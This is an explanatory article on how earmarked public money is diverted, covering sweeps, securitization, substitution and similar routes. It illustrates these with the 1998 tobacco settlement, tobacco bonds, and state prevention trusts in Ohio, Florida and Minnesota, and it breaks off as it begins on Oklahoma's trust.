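# Diversion of Earmarked Public Money: How Protected Funds Are Raided and What Has Stopped It

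## What earmarked money is and how it gets redirected

Most tax revenue has no particular destination. Income tax, for example, goes into a common pot that American budget documents call the general fund, and legislators decide how to divide it. An earmark works differently: it is a rule that lets a government spend a given stream of money only on a stated purpose. A fuel tax might pay only for roads, or a lottery only for sport and the arts. The tax, fee, settlement or lottery income that the rule covers is dedicated revenue. (American politicians also use "earmark" for a project that a member of Congress adds to a spending bill for the home district. That is another subject.)

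According to the White House's *Trust Funds and Federal Funds* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual budget, federal trust funds, one kind of earmarked account, took in about $1.8 trillion in 2025, or 35 percent of the government's receipts. Earmarking is attractive partly for political reasons. The Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress, has suggested that taxpayers may accept a tax more readily when they know what it buys. Earmarking also gives the people who depend on a program some assurance that the money will keep coming, though often it does not. Diversion is any use of earmarked money, open or indirect, that leaves the stated purpose with less than the government promised.

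### How a government sets money aside

Earmarking takes two legal steps. First, a law dedicates revenue to a purpose, and the treasury records the money in a separate account. Second, someone must give permission to spend it. For example, part of what the US government earns from offshore mineral leases goes into the Land and Water Conservation Fund. This is a special fund, the federal term for an earmarked account that the law does not call a trust fund, and money in a special fund cannot be spent until Congress appropriates it. A fund can therefore hold a large balance while the work it is meant to pay for goes unfunded.

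Congress gives most programs permission to spend one year at a time, and an agency that has not committed such money by September 30, when the US fiscal year ends, usually loses the right to do so. An agency commits money by making an obligation, a legally binding promise to pay, such as a signed grant. The cash may follow months or years later. The White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026) describes two arrangements that provide funding further ahead. An advance appropriation is money that Congress votes one or more years before the year in which an agency can spend it. A mandatory appropriation is spending authority in a permanent law, which needs no yearly vote. Under either arrangement, a program starts the year with its funding already approved, but Congress can still pass a rescission, a law that cancels spending authority already granted.

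### Trust funds and trusts

In a legal trust, trustees hold property for beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees ignore the terms. A budget trust fund is a government account with "trust fund" in its name, and the legislature can usually change it by ordinary law. The federal government owns the assets of most of its trust funds. *Federal Trust and Other Earmarked Funds* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, explains that the government has no fiduciary duty to the people these funds serve. By changing the law, the government can lower a fund's payments or change its purpose.

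The White House concedes that the "trust fund" label is arbitrary in many cases. Veterans pay into two life insurance funds that do much the same job, but only one is classified as a trust fund. GAO similarly found that the Superfund for hazardous waste is a trust fund while the Nuclear Waste Fund is not. In 1994 Congress set up a Violent Crime Reduction Trust Fund with no dedicated revenue, and budget officials declined to count it as a trust fund.

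The government does hold some money in real trust. It manages funds that belong to Indian tribes, and it keeps federal employees' retirement savings in the Thrift Savings Fund. Both are outside the federal budget because the money is not the government's.

A budget trust fund's protection is mostly political. The Congressional Research Service calls the promise behind such a fund a political commitment, not a binding one, and cites the view that "a trust fund is only as secure as its beneficiaries are powerful." Franklin Roosevelt insisted on payroll taxes for Social Security so that, he reportedly said, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program." Workers who have paid in for decades know what they are owed, and they vote. A disease prevention program has no such constituency because the people it protects don't know they would otherwise have fallen ill.

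When a federal trust fund takes in more than it pays out, the law generally requires officials to invest the surplus in Treasury securities, and the Treasury spends the cash on other things. People often complain about this, but it is borrowing, and would become diversion only if the government failed to repay the fund. The fund can redeem the securities later, although the government will then have to tax, borrow or cut other spending to find the money.

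### Binding the next legislature

A legislature ordinarily cannot forbid its successors to touch earmarked money, because they have the same powers it had. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that acts that try to limit the power of later parliaments "bind not" (quoted in Sanders 2021, *State Con Law Case of the Week*). He borrowed his reasoning from Cicero, who argued that repealing a law also repeals any clause in it that prohibits repeal.

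American courts apply the same principle, and where two statutes flatly conflict they follow the later one. An earmark in an ordinary statute therefore lasts only until the legislature passes a conflicting one, which may be a single line in a budget bill. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argued that legislatures should be free to bind their successors, partly because a government that can make a credible promise gets better terms. For example, a lender might charge less interest if a future government needed a supermajority to repudiate the debt. They were arguing against nearly everyone, and they acknowledged that the Supreme Court treats the rule against binding successors as an axiom.

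Three things can override it. The first is a constitution, which a legislature normally cannot amend by an ordinary vote. An earmark in a state constitution therefore survives a change of majority, at least for the money its wording covers.

The law on the other two, contracts and property rights, goes back to *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), a case about a corrupt land sale. In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold a large tract of western land after the buyers had promised some of its members a share. A later legislature annulled the sale, but by then the first buyers had resold land to people who knew nothing of the bribes. The Supreme Court protected those purchasers. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that one legislature can repeal whatever an earlier one could pass, but held that when a law is in its nature a contract, and people have acquired rights under it, repeal cannot take those rights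 away. Justice William Johnson, writing separately about property, said that legislators "have lost all control over" a thing once they have conveyed it to somebody.

Contracts have proved to be an incomplete protection. The constitutional clause on which Marshall relied applies only to the states, as the Center for the Study of Federalism notes. Even against a state, it has limits. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Court let a state outlaw lottery tickets although it had earlier chartered a lottery, because no legislature can bargain away its power to protect public health, safety and morals. Congress has even more freedom than the states. The Fed Circuit Blog's *United States v. Winstar Corp* summarizes a 1996 case in which Congress had changed the rules under which the government had made agreements with financial institutions. The Court held the government liable for damages, so the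 institutions could win compensation but not get the old rules back.

Most earmarks have a more basic problem, which is that they involve no other party. When a legislature dedicates a tax to parks, it signs no contract and gives nobody title to the money.

### Six routes of diversion

Suppose a state charges $2 on every new tire and earmarks the money for clearing illegal tire dumps. The money can be diverted in six ways.

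The most direct way to redirect earmarked money is a sweep, a transfer of a special fund's balance into the general budget. For example, a legislature short of cash in a recession might move $30 million out of its tire fund. The transfer does at least show up in the fund's own accounts.

A cut at source takes money before it reaches the fund. The legislature might halve the tire fund's share of the fee for the next ten years and count the saving toward the cost of a new farm program. A cut to one program that pays for another is called an offset. Congress has a standing reason to look for offsets because the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 generally requires that new laws on taxes and mandatory spending not increase the deficit. A mandatory appropriation that runs for years is meant to protect a fund, but it also makes the fund attractive to cut because the saving on paper is large.

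A government can also sell the right to future earmarked revenue for cash now, usually through bonds. This is called securitization. For example, investors might give the state $300 million for the next 25 years of tire fees, and the governor might use the cash to close this year's deficit. The sale would divert nothing if the state spent all $300 million on the dumps. But once the cash has been spent elsewhere, a later legislature will find the loss very hard to undo, because the bondholders have a contractual right to the fees, which was never true of the dumps.

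A legislature can redirect money without taking it out of the fund by broadening the fund's stated purpose. It redefines tire cleanup to include "roadside appearance," and the highway department uses the money to buy mowers. Posner and Vermeule discuss a similar evasion, in which legislators get around a ban on bicycles in a park by closing the park and reopening it as a "recreational area." This did not worry them much, because courts regularly deal with evasion, for example in tax cases. But if the original law gave only a broad purpose, such as "public health" or "the environment," a court may have no basis for ruling that the new use falls outside it.

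Withholding works on money with a deadline. For example, an agency can delay signing $20 million in cleanup grants until the fiscal year ends and its authority to sign them expires. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 governs this practice at the federal level. A president who asks Congress to cancel money may withhold it for up to 45 days while Congress considers the request, and must release it if Congress does not agree. A pocket rescission is a request sent so late in the fiscal year that the money expires during the wait.

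GAO's *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?* (2025) concludes that pocket rescissions are illegal. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), GAO reads the act as implicitly requiring the money to be released while agencies still have time to use it, since nobody can make expired funds available. The White House budget office replies that the act does not expressly forbid a late request. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. In 2025 it let a $4.9 billion cancellation of foreign aid stand because the plaintiffs probably could not sue, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (2026). Money without an expiry date, which includes most of what permanent laws provide, is safe from this maneuver. Obligated money is also largely safe, because a signed grant remains in force after the fiscal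 year ends.

The last route, substitution, is the hardest to see. A government cuts ordinary funding for a purpose because earmarked money now covers it, a practice known in US law as supplanting. For example, a state that used to clear dumps with general taxes starts using the tire fee instead and spends the general taxes on prisons. The opposite principle, additionality, holds that earmarked money should add to government spending, not replace it. The term is familiar in Britain from arguments over the National Lottery.

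### A clean audit and a missing $35 million

Suppose a program receives $100 million a year in ordinary funding. Voters approve a tax that adds $40 million in earmarked money, and they reasonably expect a $140 million program. The legislature then cuts the ordinary funding to $65 million.

| | Before the earmark | What voters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary funding | $100 million | $100 million | $65 million |
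| Earmarked money | none | $40 million | $40 million |
| Total | $100 million | $140 million | $105 million |

The program gains $5 million. The other $35 million in effect funded whatever the legislature did with the ordinary money it freed, even though the program spent every earmarked dollar as the law required.

An auditor who examines the fund will find $40 million coming in, $40 million going out, and an invoice for a proper purpose behind each payment. The audit will correctly come back clean, because the $35 million was diverted through the general budget, in a bill that need not mention the fund. To find the diversion, the auditor would have to add up spending on the purpose from every source and compare the total with spending in the years before the tax.

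The earmark's effect should be measured against what the legislature would have spent without it. If a recession would have pushed ordinary funding down to $80 million anyway, the earmark added $25 million and displaced only $15 million. Or if costs rose by 5 percent, $105 million now buys what $100 million used to, and the program has gained nothing. A budget director can nearly always argue that the cut was coming regardless. A law can prevent some of these disputes by setting a floor under ordinary funding, say at last year's level, though inflation erodes any floor fixed in dollars.

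When a purpose draws on both dedicated and general revenue, a legislature can let one shrink as the other grows. This opportunity is common. GAO's *Federal Trust Funds and Other Dedicated Funds* studied 13 funds, and 11 of them received general revenue alongside their dedicated revenue.

### Lawful and unlawful diversion

Nobody in that example broke the law. Unlawful diversion happens when officials spend earmarked money outside its purpose while the earmark is still in force. According to the White House, US agencies may use funds only for purposes specified in law, so a highway official who bought mowers with tire money before the legislature had changed the wording would be breaking the law. A legislature that changes the wording first has reallocated the money lawfully, even if the people who paid the fee object. The same is true of a sweep, an offset or a cut in ordinary funding, unless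 a constitution, a contract, a property right or a statute still in force prevents it.

Most well-documented diversions were of this lawful kind. For example, states used tobacco settlement money to balance their budgets, and Congress repeatedly cut the Prevention and Public Health Fund, a federal fund for preventing disease.

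## The 1998 tobacco settlement and the states' budgets

In the mid-1990s more than 40 states sued the big cigarette companies to recover money spent on treating smokers, especially through Medicaid, the health program for poor people that states and the federal government jointly fund. The states accused the companies of withholding what they knew about the harm of smoking and manipulating nicotine levels to keep customers addicted. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas settled on their own. In November 1998 the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard.

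The 1998 tobacco settlement was the largest civil settlement in American history, according to *Tobacco Settlement* (Shames, 2007), a GAO official's testimony to a Senate committee. The states dropped their claims, and in return the companies accepted limits on advertising and agreed to make payments forever, including an estimated $200 billion over the first 25 years.

### How the companies' payments are calculated

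The *Master Settlement Agreement* sets annual base payments that rise from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion in 2018 and stay at that level afterward. An independent auditor then adjusts the base. The inflation adjustment raises it by at least 3 percent a year, compounded. The companies owe less when they ship fewer cigarettes than they did in 1997, though higher company profits can make that reduction smaller.

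Suppose shipments are 60 percent below the 1997 level and the annual inflation increase has been 3 percent for 25 years. The drop in shipments cuts the $9 billion base to $3.6 billion. Multiplying that by about 2.09 for inflation gives $7.5 billion before other deductions. The actual payment in 2024 was $5.8 billion, the smallest since payments began, according to Bloomberg's *Riskiest Tobacco Bonds Slide as a Drop in Smoking Hits Payments* (2024). Each state gets a fixed percentage, about 13 percent each for California and New York and 1.4 percent for Colorado.

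In the early 2000s analysts expected smoking to decline by just under 2 percent a year, and some thought inflation would more than make up for the decline. Cigarette shipments fell much faster than that, from about 442 billion in 1999 to 166 billion in 2024, a drop of 62 percent, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Up in Smoke*, a history of the city's tobacco bonds.

Lawyers have argued over one further deduction for two decades. Cigarette makers that never signed the agreement owe nothing under it, so they could undercut those that did. The payments therefore shrink if the signatories' market share falls more than two percentage points below its 1997 level and economists find that the agreement was a significant cause. Each point lost beyond the first two cuts the payments by 3 percent, up to a limit after which the formula changes, so a seven-point fall would cut them by 15 percent.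 A state can escape this cut by "diligently" enforcing a law that makes the non-signers put comparable sums in escrow.

The companies dispute whether a state was diligent, and they have withheld money while arbitrators decide. Ohio won a ruling in March 2025 about its enforcement in 2005, 2006 and 2007, according to Octus' *Smoke Signals From Buckeye Tobacco April Payment Underscore Sectorwide Scarcity*.

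### Why the states could spend it on anything

The agreement put no restrictions on how states used their payments. Each state settled the matter in an order filed in its own courts, according to *Staff Figure Setting FY 2026-27 Tobacco Revenue* (Shen, 2026), a briefing for the Colorado legislature's budget committee. Colorado's order left the decision to the legislature, while New York's divided the money among the state, New York City and the other counties.

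The negotiators earmarked money when they wanted to. The agreement set up a national foundation to reduce youth smoking, with its own stream of payments, and required the companies to pay $50 million into a fund for enforcing the agreement and investigating tobacco companies. It also restricts what the companies may advocate about the use of the settlement proceeds, but places no matching restriction on the states.

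A clause restricting how states spent the money would also have been hard to enforce, because only the settling states and the companies can sue over a breach. A state is unlikely to sue itself, and a cigarette company has little reason to demand that a state spend more on helping its customers quit. The opioid settlements written two decades later did specify permitted uses.

Many states later restricted the money. GAO counted six where voters did so by ballot initiative and 30 where the legislature passed a law. But only a few states gave the money stronger protection than an ordinary law.

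### What states spend on tobacco prevention

Since the settlement, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, and several health charities have published a yearly count of state spending on programs that help smokers quit and keep young people from starting. According to the 2026 report, *Broken Promises to Our Children*, states are spending $728.6 million on these programs in fiscal 2026, or 22 percent of the $3.3 billion recommended by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Only Maine meets its recommended level, and seventeen states spend less than a tenth of theirs.

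Newspapers usually report that states spend 3.4 percent of their tobacco revenue on prevention, or $728.6 million of $21.7 billion. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue* divides that revenue into about $14.7 billion from tobacco taxes and $7 billion from settlement payments, which probably include payments to the four states that settled separately. Prevention spending is about 10 percent of the settlement payments alone.

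Tobacco taxes do not belong in the calculation if the complaint is that states broke a promise about the settlement. States taxed cigarettes long before 1998 and have often raised those taxes for other purposes. Colorado voters, for example, approved a tobacco and nicotine tax in 2020 that will provide about $205 million for preschool in the coming fiscal year. That money is going where the ballot measure directed it, so it would be odd to count it as withheld from smoking prevention.

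But the 10 percent figure also overstates the share of settlement money that states spend on prevention, because the $728.6 million includes programs that tobacco taxes pay for. Colorado expects to put about $34 million into its tobacco education fund in fiscal 2027, all of it from taxes, and allocates none of its settlement money to tobacco prevention. The true share across the states could be much lower than 10 percent.

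The comparison with the CDC's recommendation avoids this problem. Paying for the full $3.3 billion the CDC recommends would take about 15 percent of all tobacco revenue, or 47 percent of the settlement payments.

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending* gives the amounts for every year since 1999. These are the main turning points:

| Fiscal year | State spending on tobacco prevention |
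|---|---|
| 1999 | $300.1 million |
| 2002 | $749.7 million |
| 2005 | $538.2 million |
| 2008 | $717.2 million |
| 2012 | $456.7 million |
| 2017 | $491.6 million |
| 2018 | $721.6 million |
| 2025 | $764.8 million |
| 2026 | $728.6 million |

Before 1999, only Arizona, California and Massachusetts spent anything on tobacco prevention. The settlement very likely created prevention programs that would not otherwise have existed, but the states did not protect them. Spending fell by 28 percent between 2002 and 2005, when state budgets were weak, and by 36 percent between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis. It has since recovered in nominal dollars, but consumer prices have risen by roughly 80 percent since 2002, so this year's money buys a little over half of what it did then.

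### Where the rest went

Congress ordered GAO to track the money in its early years, and GAO surveyed the 46 states annually. This is how they allocated about $56 billion in fiscal years 2000 to 2005, including cash they had raised by borrowing against later payments:

| Use | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | $16.8 billion | 30.0% |
| Budget shortfalls | $12.8 billion | 22.9% |
| Not yet allocated | $6.6 billion | 11.9% |
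| General purposes | $4.0 billion | 7.1% |
| Infrastructure | $3.4 billion | 6.0% |
| Education | $3.1 billion | 5.5% |
| Payments on tobacco bonds | $3.0 billion | 5.4% |
| Social services, reserves and tax cuts | $2.4 billion | 4.3% |
| Tobacco growers and tobacco-growing regions | $2.0 billion | 3.6% |
| Tobacco control | $1.9 billion | 3.5% |

States gave slightly more of the settlement money to tobacco growers and tobacco-growing areas than to anti-smoking programs. The share used to cover deficits varied sharply with the states' finances, falling from 44 percent in fiscal 2004 to 4 percent in fiscal 2005.

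Some of the settlement money counted as health care spending surely went to respectable uses, such as adult health insurance in Pennsylvania and cancer screening in Maryland. But a good deal went to Medicaid, which states had to fund anyway. Illinois, for example, allocated money to Medicaid drugs, and GAO's categories don't show whether this bought more drugs or freed general tax revenue for something else.

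Colorado's current accounts show the same difficulty. The state expects $72.3 million from the settlement in fiscal 2027, down from $83.0 million two years earlier. The largest share, 28.7 percent, pays for home visits by nurses. Children's health insurance gets 18 percent, and the University of Colorado's health sciences center gets 17.5 percent, a small part of which it must spend on research into tobacco-related cancer. Another 8 percent goes to lease payments for a medical campus. Smaller amounts pay for AIDS drugs, immunizations, a veterans' fund and the state's legal costs in tobacco disputes.

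Shen also considered whether the legislature could save money by using more of the settlement, instead of general taxes, to fund children's insurance and two other programs. Shen discussed this substitution as an ordinary budget option. The objection was practical: settlement revenue is shrinking, so the savings would not last.

Kentucky uses some of its settlement money to help smokers quit. According to a presentation to the Kentucky Legislature, the state received $118.3 million in fiscal 2023. The Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services' *Tobacco Settlement Agreement Funds* (2026) lists $2.0 million for smoking cessation in fiscal 2024 and $1.9 million in fiscal 2025. The settlement alone funds the state's telephone quit line, which took 6,305 calls in fiscal 2025. Much larger sums went to child care and to home visits for families.

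### Selling the future payments

Colorado borrowed against its next settlement payment to get through the 2009 recession, and did so again during the pandemic. It recently still owed $53.8 million. The state now repays about $1.2 million a year, and Shen notes that at this rate it will need decades to finish. Other governments borrowed far more against their future settlement payments by selling bonds.

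In November 1999, New York City became the first to raise cash by selling its future settlement payments. It created a separate corporation that dealt only with tobacco money and sold it the right to those payments. The corporation then sold bonds to investors and passed most of the cash to the city, keeping some in reserve. In such deals, the cigarette companies' April payments go to a trustee, who pays the bondholders what they are due. Anything left over can go to the government, although many deals use it to retire bonds early. Once the corporation has repaid its debts, the government gets its payments back. Because the corporation is legally separate, investors normally have no claim on taxes if the payments fall short.

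How much cash such a sale raises depends on present value, meaning what a future payment is worth today. At 6 percent interest, a dollar due next year is worth about 94 cents now, because 94 cents would grow to a dollar in a year. For a payment C that arrives every year for n years at interest rate r, the formula is:

PV = C × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] / r

A state that expects $100 million a year for 25 years could therefore sell that income for about $1.28 billion, before fees and reserves. It gives up $2.5 billion in future payments, and the difference is 25 years of interest at 6 percent. If the state put the $1.28 billion in an endowment that also earned 6 percent, it could pay itself the same $100 million a year for 25 years.

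Now suppose that smoking declines faster than expected, and each payment after the first is 4 percent smaller than the one before. At the same interest rate, those payments were worth about $920 million on the day of the sale. The investors have overpaid by about $360 million, and the state keeps the cash. This was a real argument for selling, since a state that kept its payments bore the risk of a decline in smoking itself.

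Louisiana and South Carolina put the proceeds of their tobacco bonds into endowments. But ten of the 14 issuers (13 states and the District of Columbia) in a table compiled by the New York City Comptroller used at least some of theirs for budget relief. The table does not list tobacco control as the main use for any of them.

Ohio made one of the largest sales. In October 2007 the state's Buckeye Tobacco Settlement Financing Authority issued $5.53 billion of bonds, according to its *Quarterly Report For the Period Ended June 30, 2008* (2008). The state received $5.05 billion, of which $4.11 billion was for school buildings and $938 million for colleges and universities. The borrowing cost was 6.29 percent. If tobacco payments met the forecast, the authority would clear the debt in 2031 after paying investors $11.1 billion, or about $2.20 for every dollar the state received. Ohio also moved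 $96 million of interest earned on the unspent cash into its general fund.

The forecast was wrong, and by 2019 falling cigarette sales had put the bonds on course to default as soon as 2024. In February 2020 the authority replaced them with $5.35 billion of new bonds, and the earliest the payments might return to the state moved to 2052, according to *Ohio Buckeye tobacco refunding took debt off default track* (Shields, 2020). Ohio's 2025 payment of $222.6 million was still its lowest ever, and in December the authority had to take $24.9 million from its reserve to cover an interest payment. The schools have their buildings, but paying for them will take at least 45 years of Ohio's tobacco money, and legislators who want to spend more on prevention before 2052 will have to find the money elsewhere.

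The first outright default came in June 2026, when the tobacco corporation of Nassau County, New York, missed a $35.9 million principal payment due on June 1. It also owed $8.3 million of interest that day, and had received only $14.7 million in April, according to Tobacco Reporter. Its auditors had warned, in financial statements published by the county, that the corporation did not expect to have enough money. Bloomberg's *Default shakes a US$80bil corner of Muni Market* (2026) cites an analyst who said more defaults are likely if cigarette sales keep falling at their recent pace. Nassau's bondholders will probably get their principal eventually, because the cigarette companies must keep paying, but late.

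New York City's experience suggests that sellers kept some of the risk in these sales, although Bloomberg described the sales as having moved all of it to investors. After a 2006 restructuring, the city had pledged only 37.4 percent of its tobacco revenue to bondholders and kept the rest. When money for the bonds ran short again, the city's corporation agreed in December 2024 to use the city's share as well, as needed, until June 2028. The original deal did not require this, but the city wanted to avoid a default until it could refinance. The money would otherwise have gone into the city budget.

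### Was it diversion at all?

State officials have a serious defense for spending the settlement money on general expenses. The states sued to recover the cost of treating smokers, which they had already paid out of general taxes, leaving less for schools. On this view, the settlement was a refund that the states could spend as they chose, just as a patient whose insurer reimburses a hospital bill has no duty to spend the money on medicine.

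The legal details give this some support. GAO described the payments as reimbursement for past health care costs, and smoking-related health costs helped determine each state's share. Colorado counts the money as a damage award, which exempts it from the state's constitutional limit on revenue. The agreement also contained no earmark, so a state that hadn't passed its own broke no rule by using the payments to balance its budget.

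According to the opening statements of the *Master Settlement Agreement*, the states had sued partly to further their public health policies, including "a significant reduction in smoking by Youth," and the settlement would bring them "significant funding for the advancement of public health." The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids regards this aim as a promise, and has called its annual count *Broken Promises to Our Children*. That reads a little too much into the contract, because the opening statements explain why the parties made the agreement but set no amount or deadline. The states' negotiators were also mainly attorneys general, who do not write budgets. Still, they told the public that the money was for advancing public health, so using it to reduce deficits departs from the purpose they gave.

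A better objection to the refund argument is that the payments never end. A bill for past treatment would have a fixed total, but the companies pay every year according to how many cigarettes they ship. In exchange, the states gave up future claims as well as past ones, so part of the money compensates them for treating people who have not yet fallen ill. Prevention could reduce the number of those cases, and a state that spends all of the money on roads will still have to pay to treat them.

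The refund argument therefore justifies much of the general spending, though not all of it, and it is much weaker where legislators later dedicated the money themselves. Even then, they often worded the dedication broadly. Colorado's law requires the state to dedicate most of its settlement revenue to "improving the health of the citizens of Colorado," and it names tobacco prevention as one way to do so. The home visits and children's insurance also fit that description, so the legislature can comply without spending any settlement money on tobacco prevention.

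## State tobacco-control trusts: Ohio, Oklahoma, Florida and Minnesota

A few states tried to put some of their tobacco money where later legislatures could not spend it on something else. Ohio and Oklahoma each chose one legal form. Florida and Minnesota each used two, so there are six arrangements to compare:

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio prevention endowment (2000) | Statute | $264 million in 2008 | Legislature took most of it in 2008 |
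| Florida's Lawton Chiles Endowment (1999) | Statute | $1.7 billion at launch | Legislature abolished it in 2021 |
| Minnesota tobacco endowments (1999) | Statute | About $1 billion | Legislature emptied them in 2003 |
| Florida prevention minimum (2006) | State constitution | About $58 million in its first year | Still in force |
| Oklahoma endowment trust (2000) | State constitution | $2.2 billion in 2026 | Still operating |
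| Minnesota nonprofit (1998) | Court judgment | $202 million | Spent its money as planned and closed in 2021 |

### Ohio's endowment outside the treasury

In 2000 Ohio's legislature created the Tobacco Use Prevention and Control Foundation and an endowment to pay for its work. The state treasurer had custody of the money, but the law made the foundation the trustee and specified that the fund was not part of the state treasury. Courthouse News put the endowment at $235 million. By the spring of 2008 it held $264 million.

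On April 2, 2008, with the economy slowing, Governor Ted Strickland announced a $1.5 billion stimulus plan that would take $230 million from the endowment for job creation, according to the Ohio Osteopathic Association's *Ohio Supreme Court Upholds Tobacco Fund Diversion*. The foundation's trustees tried to get the money out first by signing a $190 million contract on April 8 with the American Legacy Foundation, the national anti-smoking charity that grew out of the 1998 settlement. The same day, the legislature passed an emergency law moving all but $40 million of the endowment to a new jobs fund, and the governor signed it, according to Legal Newsline's *Ohio SC OKs diversion of tobacco funds*. The treasurer never paid the charity, and a second law abolished the foundation.

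The foundation sued, as did two former smokers who had used its quit-smoking program. They argued that in 2000 the legislature had created an irrevocable trust, which a later legislature could not undo. They won in the trial court but lost on appeal. In December 2010 the Ohio Supreme Court upheld both of the 2008 laws without dissent in *Board of Trustees of the Tobacco Use Prevention and Control Foundation* (2010).

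Midpage's *Tobacco Use Prevention & Control Found. Bd. of Trustees v. Boyce*, a case summary, sets out three main holdings. First, the endowment was state money set aside by statute, not an irrevocable trust, so a later statute could redirect it even though it was held outside the treasury. Second, the 2008 laws did not break Ohio's rule against retroactive legislation, because they applied only from then on and took away no existing rights. Third, no $190 million contract existed for the charity to enforce, because the trustees had discussed it in a closed session, in breach of Ohio's open meetings law.

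The first holding matters most for other funds. The words "trustee" and "endowment" created a budget trust fund, not a legal trust, and the former smokers did not count as beneficiaries who could enforce it. While the case was on appeal, Partnership to End Addiction (2010) quoted a blunter version of the argument, that the legislature kept its power over the settlement money because Ohio had never adopted a constitutional amendment restricting it. The contract might have been a stronger defense if the trustees had signed it months earlier, after a public meeting. They acted only after the governor had announced his plans for the money.

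By 2010 Strickland and his allies wanted the money for health programs instead of jobs, a change that won them supporters. Ohio's dentists, optometrists, community health centers and county children's agencies filed briefs asking the court to let the diversion stand. Betty Montgomery, who was attorney general when the legislature created the endowment, and Richard Finan, who was Senate president at the time, opposed the diversion.

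After the ruling, some of the $230 million went to extending Medicaid to children in families earning between two and three times the federal poverty level, according to Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Ohio Supreme Court OKs shifting Tobacco Fund money* (2010). That was a defensible use, but the diversion left nothing for the original purpose. You're the Cure (2011), a network of heart-health advocates, reported that Ohio cut all funding for tobacco prevention and quitting programs on June 30, 2010. The state could not easily refill the endowment with future settlement payments because it had sold them to bondholders in 2007.

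### Florida's endowment and its constitutional minimum

Florida settled with the tobacco companies in 1997, a year before most states. In 1999 its legislature put $1.7 billion of the settlement money into an endowment named after Lawton Chiles, the governor who had made the lawsuit possible. The endowment was meant to provide what WUSF (2021), a public radio station, called "perpetual support" for health care and biomedical research. The State Board of Administration, which invests the state's pension money, managed the endowment.

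By 2021 the endowment was worth $958 million, according to Florida Politics' *Senate agrees to scuttle Lawton Chiles Endowment Fund*. That spring the legislature voted, 28 to 12 in the Senate and 80 to 36 in the House, to liquidate it and move the money to the Budget Stabilization Fund, the state's main reserve. One sentence of the Florida Legislature's *HB 5011* (2021) repealed the statute behind the endowment, and in July the managers transferred the first $1 billion.

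Supporters of the bill argued that moving the endowment's money to the Budget Stabilization Fund would protect it from future sweeps, Florida Politics' *Gov. DeSantis signs bill to terminate Lawton Chiles Endowment Fund* reported. The money did become harder to raid, because Florida's constitution limits withdrawals from that fund to revenue shortfalls and emergencies, while only a statute had protected the endowment. But the money was no longer earmarked for health.

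In the early 2000s Florida's legislature cut its youth anti-smoking program, once among the largest in the country, to about $1 million a year. Health groups then took the issue to voters, and in 2006 about 61 percent approved what is now Article X, section 27 of the state constitution. The amendment does not hold money in a fund, but it requires the legislature to spend a minimum amount on tobacco education and prevention each year. That minimum is 15 percent of what tobacco companies paid Florida in 2005, adjusted for inflation, and at least a third of the spending must go to advertising.

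The drafters tied the minimum to a past payment, so the state owes the program just as much even if cigarette sales fall by half and the companies' payments shrink. The formula also deals with substitution, at least within tobacco prevention, because it sets the amount the legislature must spend from the settlement and not merely what a fund may be used for. Legislators cannot satisfy it by leaving a balance untouched in an account. And since the program has no endowment, a governor who needs $1 billion has no large balance to take from it.

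The minimum still depends on the legislature passing a compliant budget, and a court might hesitate to order one. That has not been a serious problem. The program received about $58 million in its first year and survived the 2021 law that abolished the endowment.

### Minnesota's nonprofit under court supervision

Minnesota was the only state to take its tobacco lawsuit to trial in 1998, and it settled that May for $6.1 billion. The consent judgment, a settlement that a judge enters as a binding order, reserved about 3 percent of the money for helping people quit smoking and related work. Attorney General Hubert Humphrey III then submitted a plan to give $202 million to a new nonprofit, the Minnesota Partnership for Action Against Tobacco, according to Minnesota Daily's *Humphrey submits plan to reduce smoking*. The nonprofit later became ClearWay Minnesota.

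The nonprofit was a private corporation with its own board. The Ramsey County District Court supervised it, and it had to report to both the court and the legislature. The most important difference from Ohio's foundation was that the money belonged to a private body under a court order. To get the money, the legislature would have had to either persuade the judge to change the judgment or take private property, because amending a statute would not have been enough.

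ClearWay Minnesota also had a 25-year lifespan, so it could spend its capital as well as its investment earnings. By the middle of 2019 it had spent $272.4 million on its operations, $70 million more than it had received from the settlement. It ran services to help people quit smoking, funded research and campaigned for tobacco laws. It closed at the end of 2021, slightly ahead of schedule. KROC News' *Minnesota Anti-Tobacco Organization Shutting Down* reported that the state's smoking rates were at a record low as ClearWay closed, and that ClearWay attributed this partly to its own programs.

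Because the fund had a fixed life, anyone who wants to help Minnesotans quit smoking now has to ask the legislature for money again. But a fund designed to spend all its money doesn't hold a growing balance for decades, and what happened to Minnesota's other tobacco money suggests that such a balance might have been diverted.

In 1999 the legislature created its own tobacco endowments by statute. They were to provide up to $21 million a year for prevention, according to Association for Nonsmokers-Minnesota's *Minnesota History*. They lasted until 2003, when the legislature faced a large deficit and took about $1 billion from them to balance the budget. The nonprofit kept its money during that deficit.

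But the court protected only 3 percent of the settlement. The rest went to the state with no comparable restriction, and most of Minnesota's tobacco revenue goes into the general budget, according to the Star Tribune.

### Oklahoma's trust in the constitution

Oklahoma's political leaders wanted to protect much more. In 2000 the governor, the attorney general and legislative leaders agreed to put the settlement into a separate structure, and voters added the Tobacco Settlement Endowment Trust (TSET) to the state constitution as Article X, section 40.

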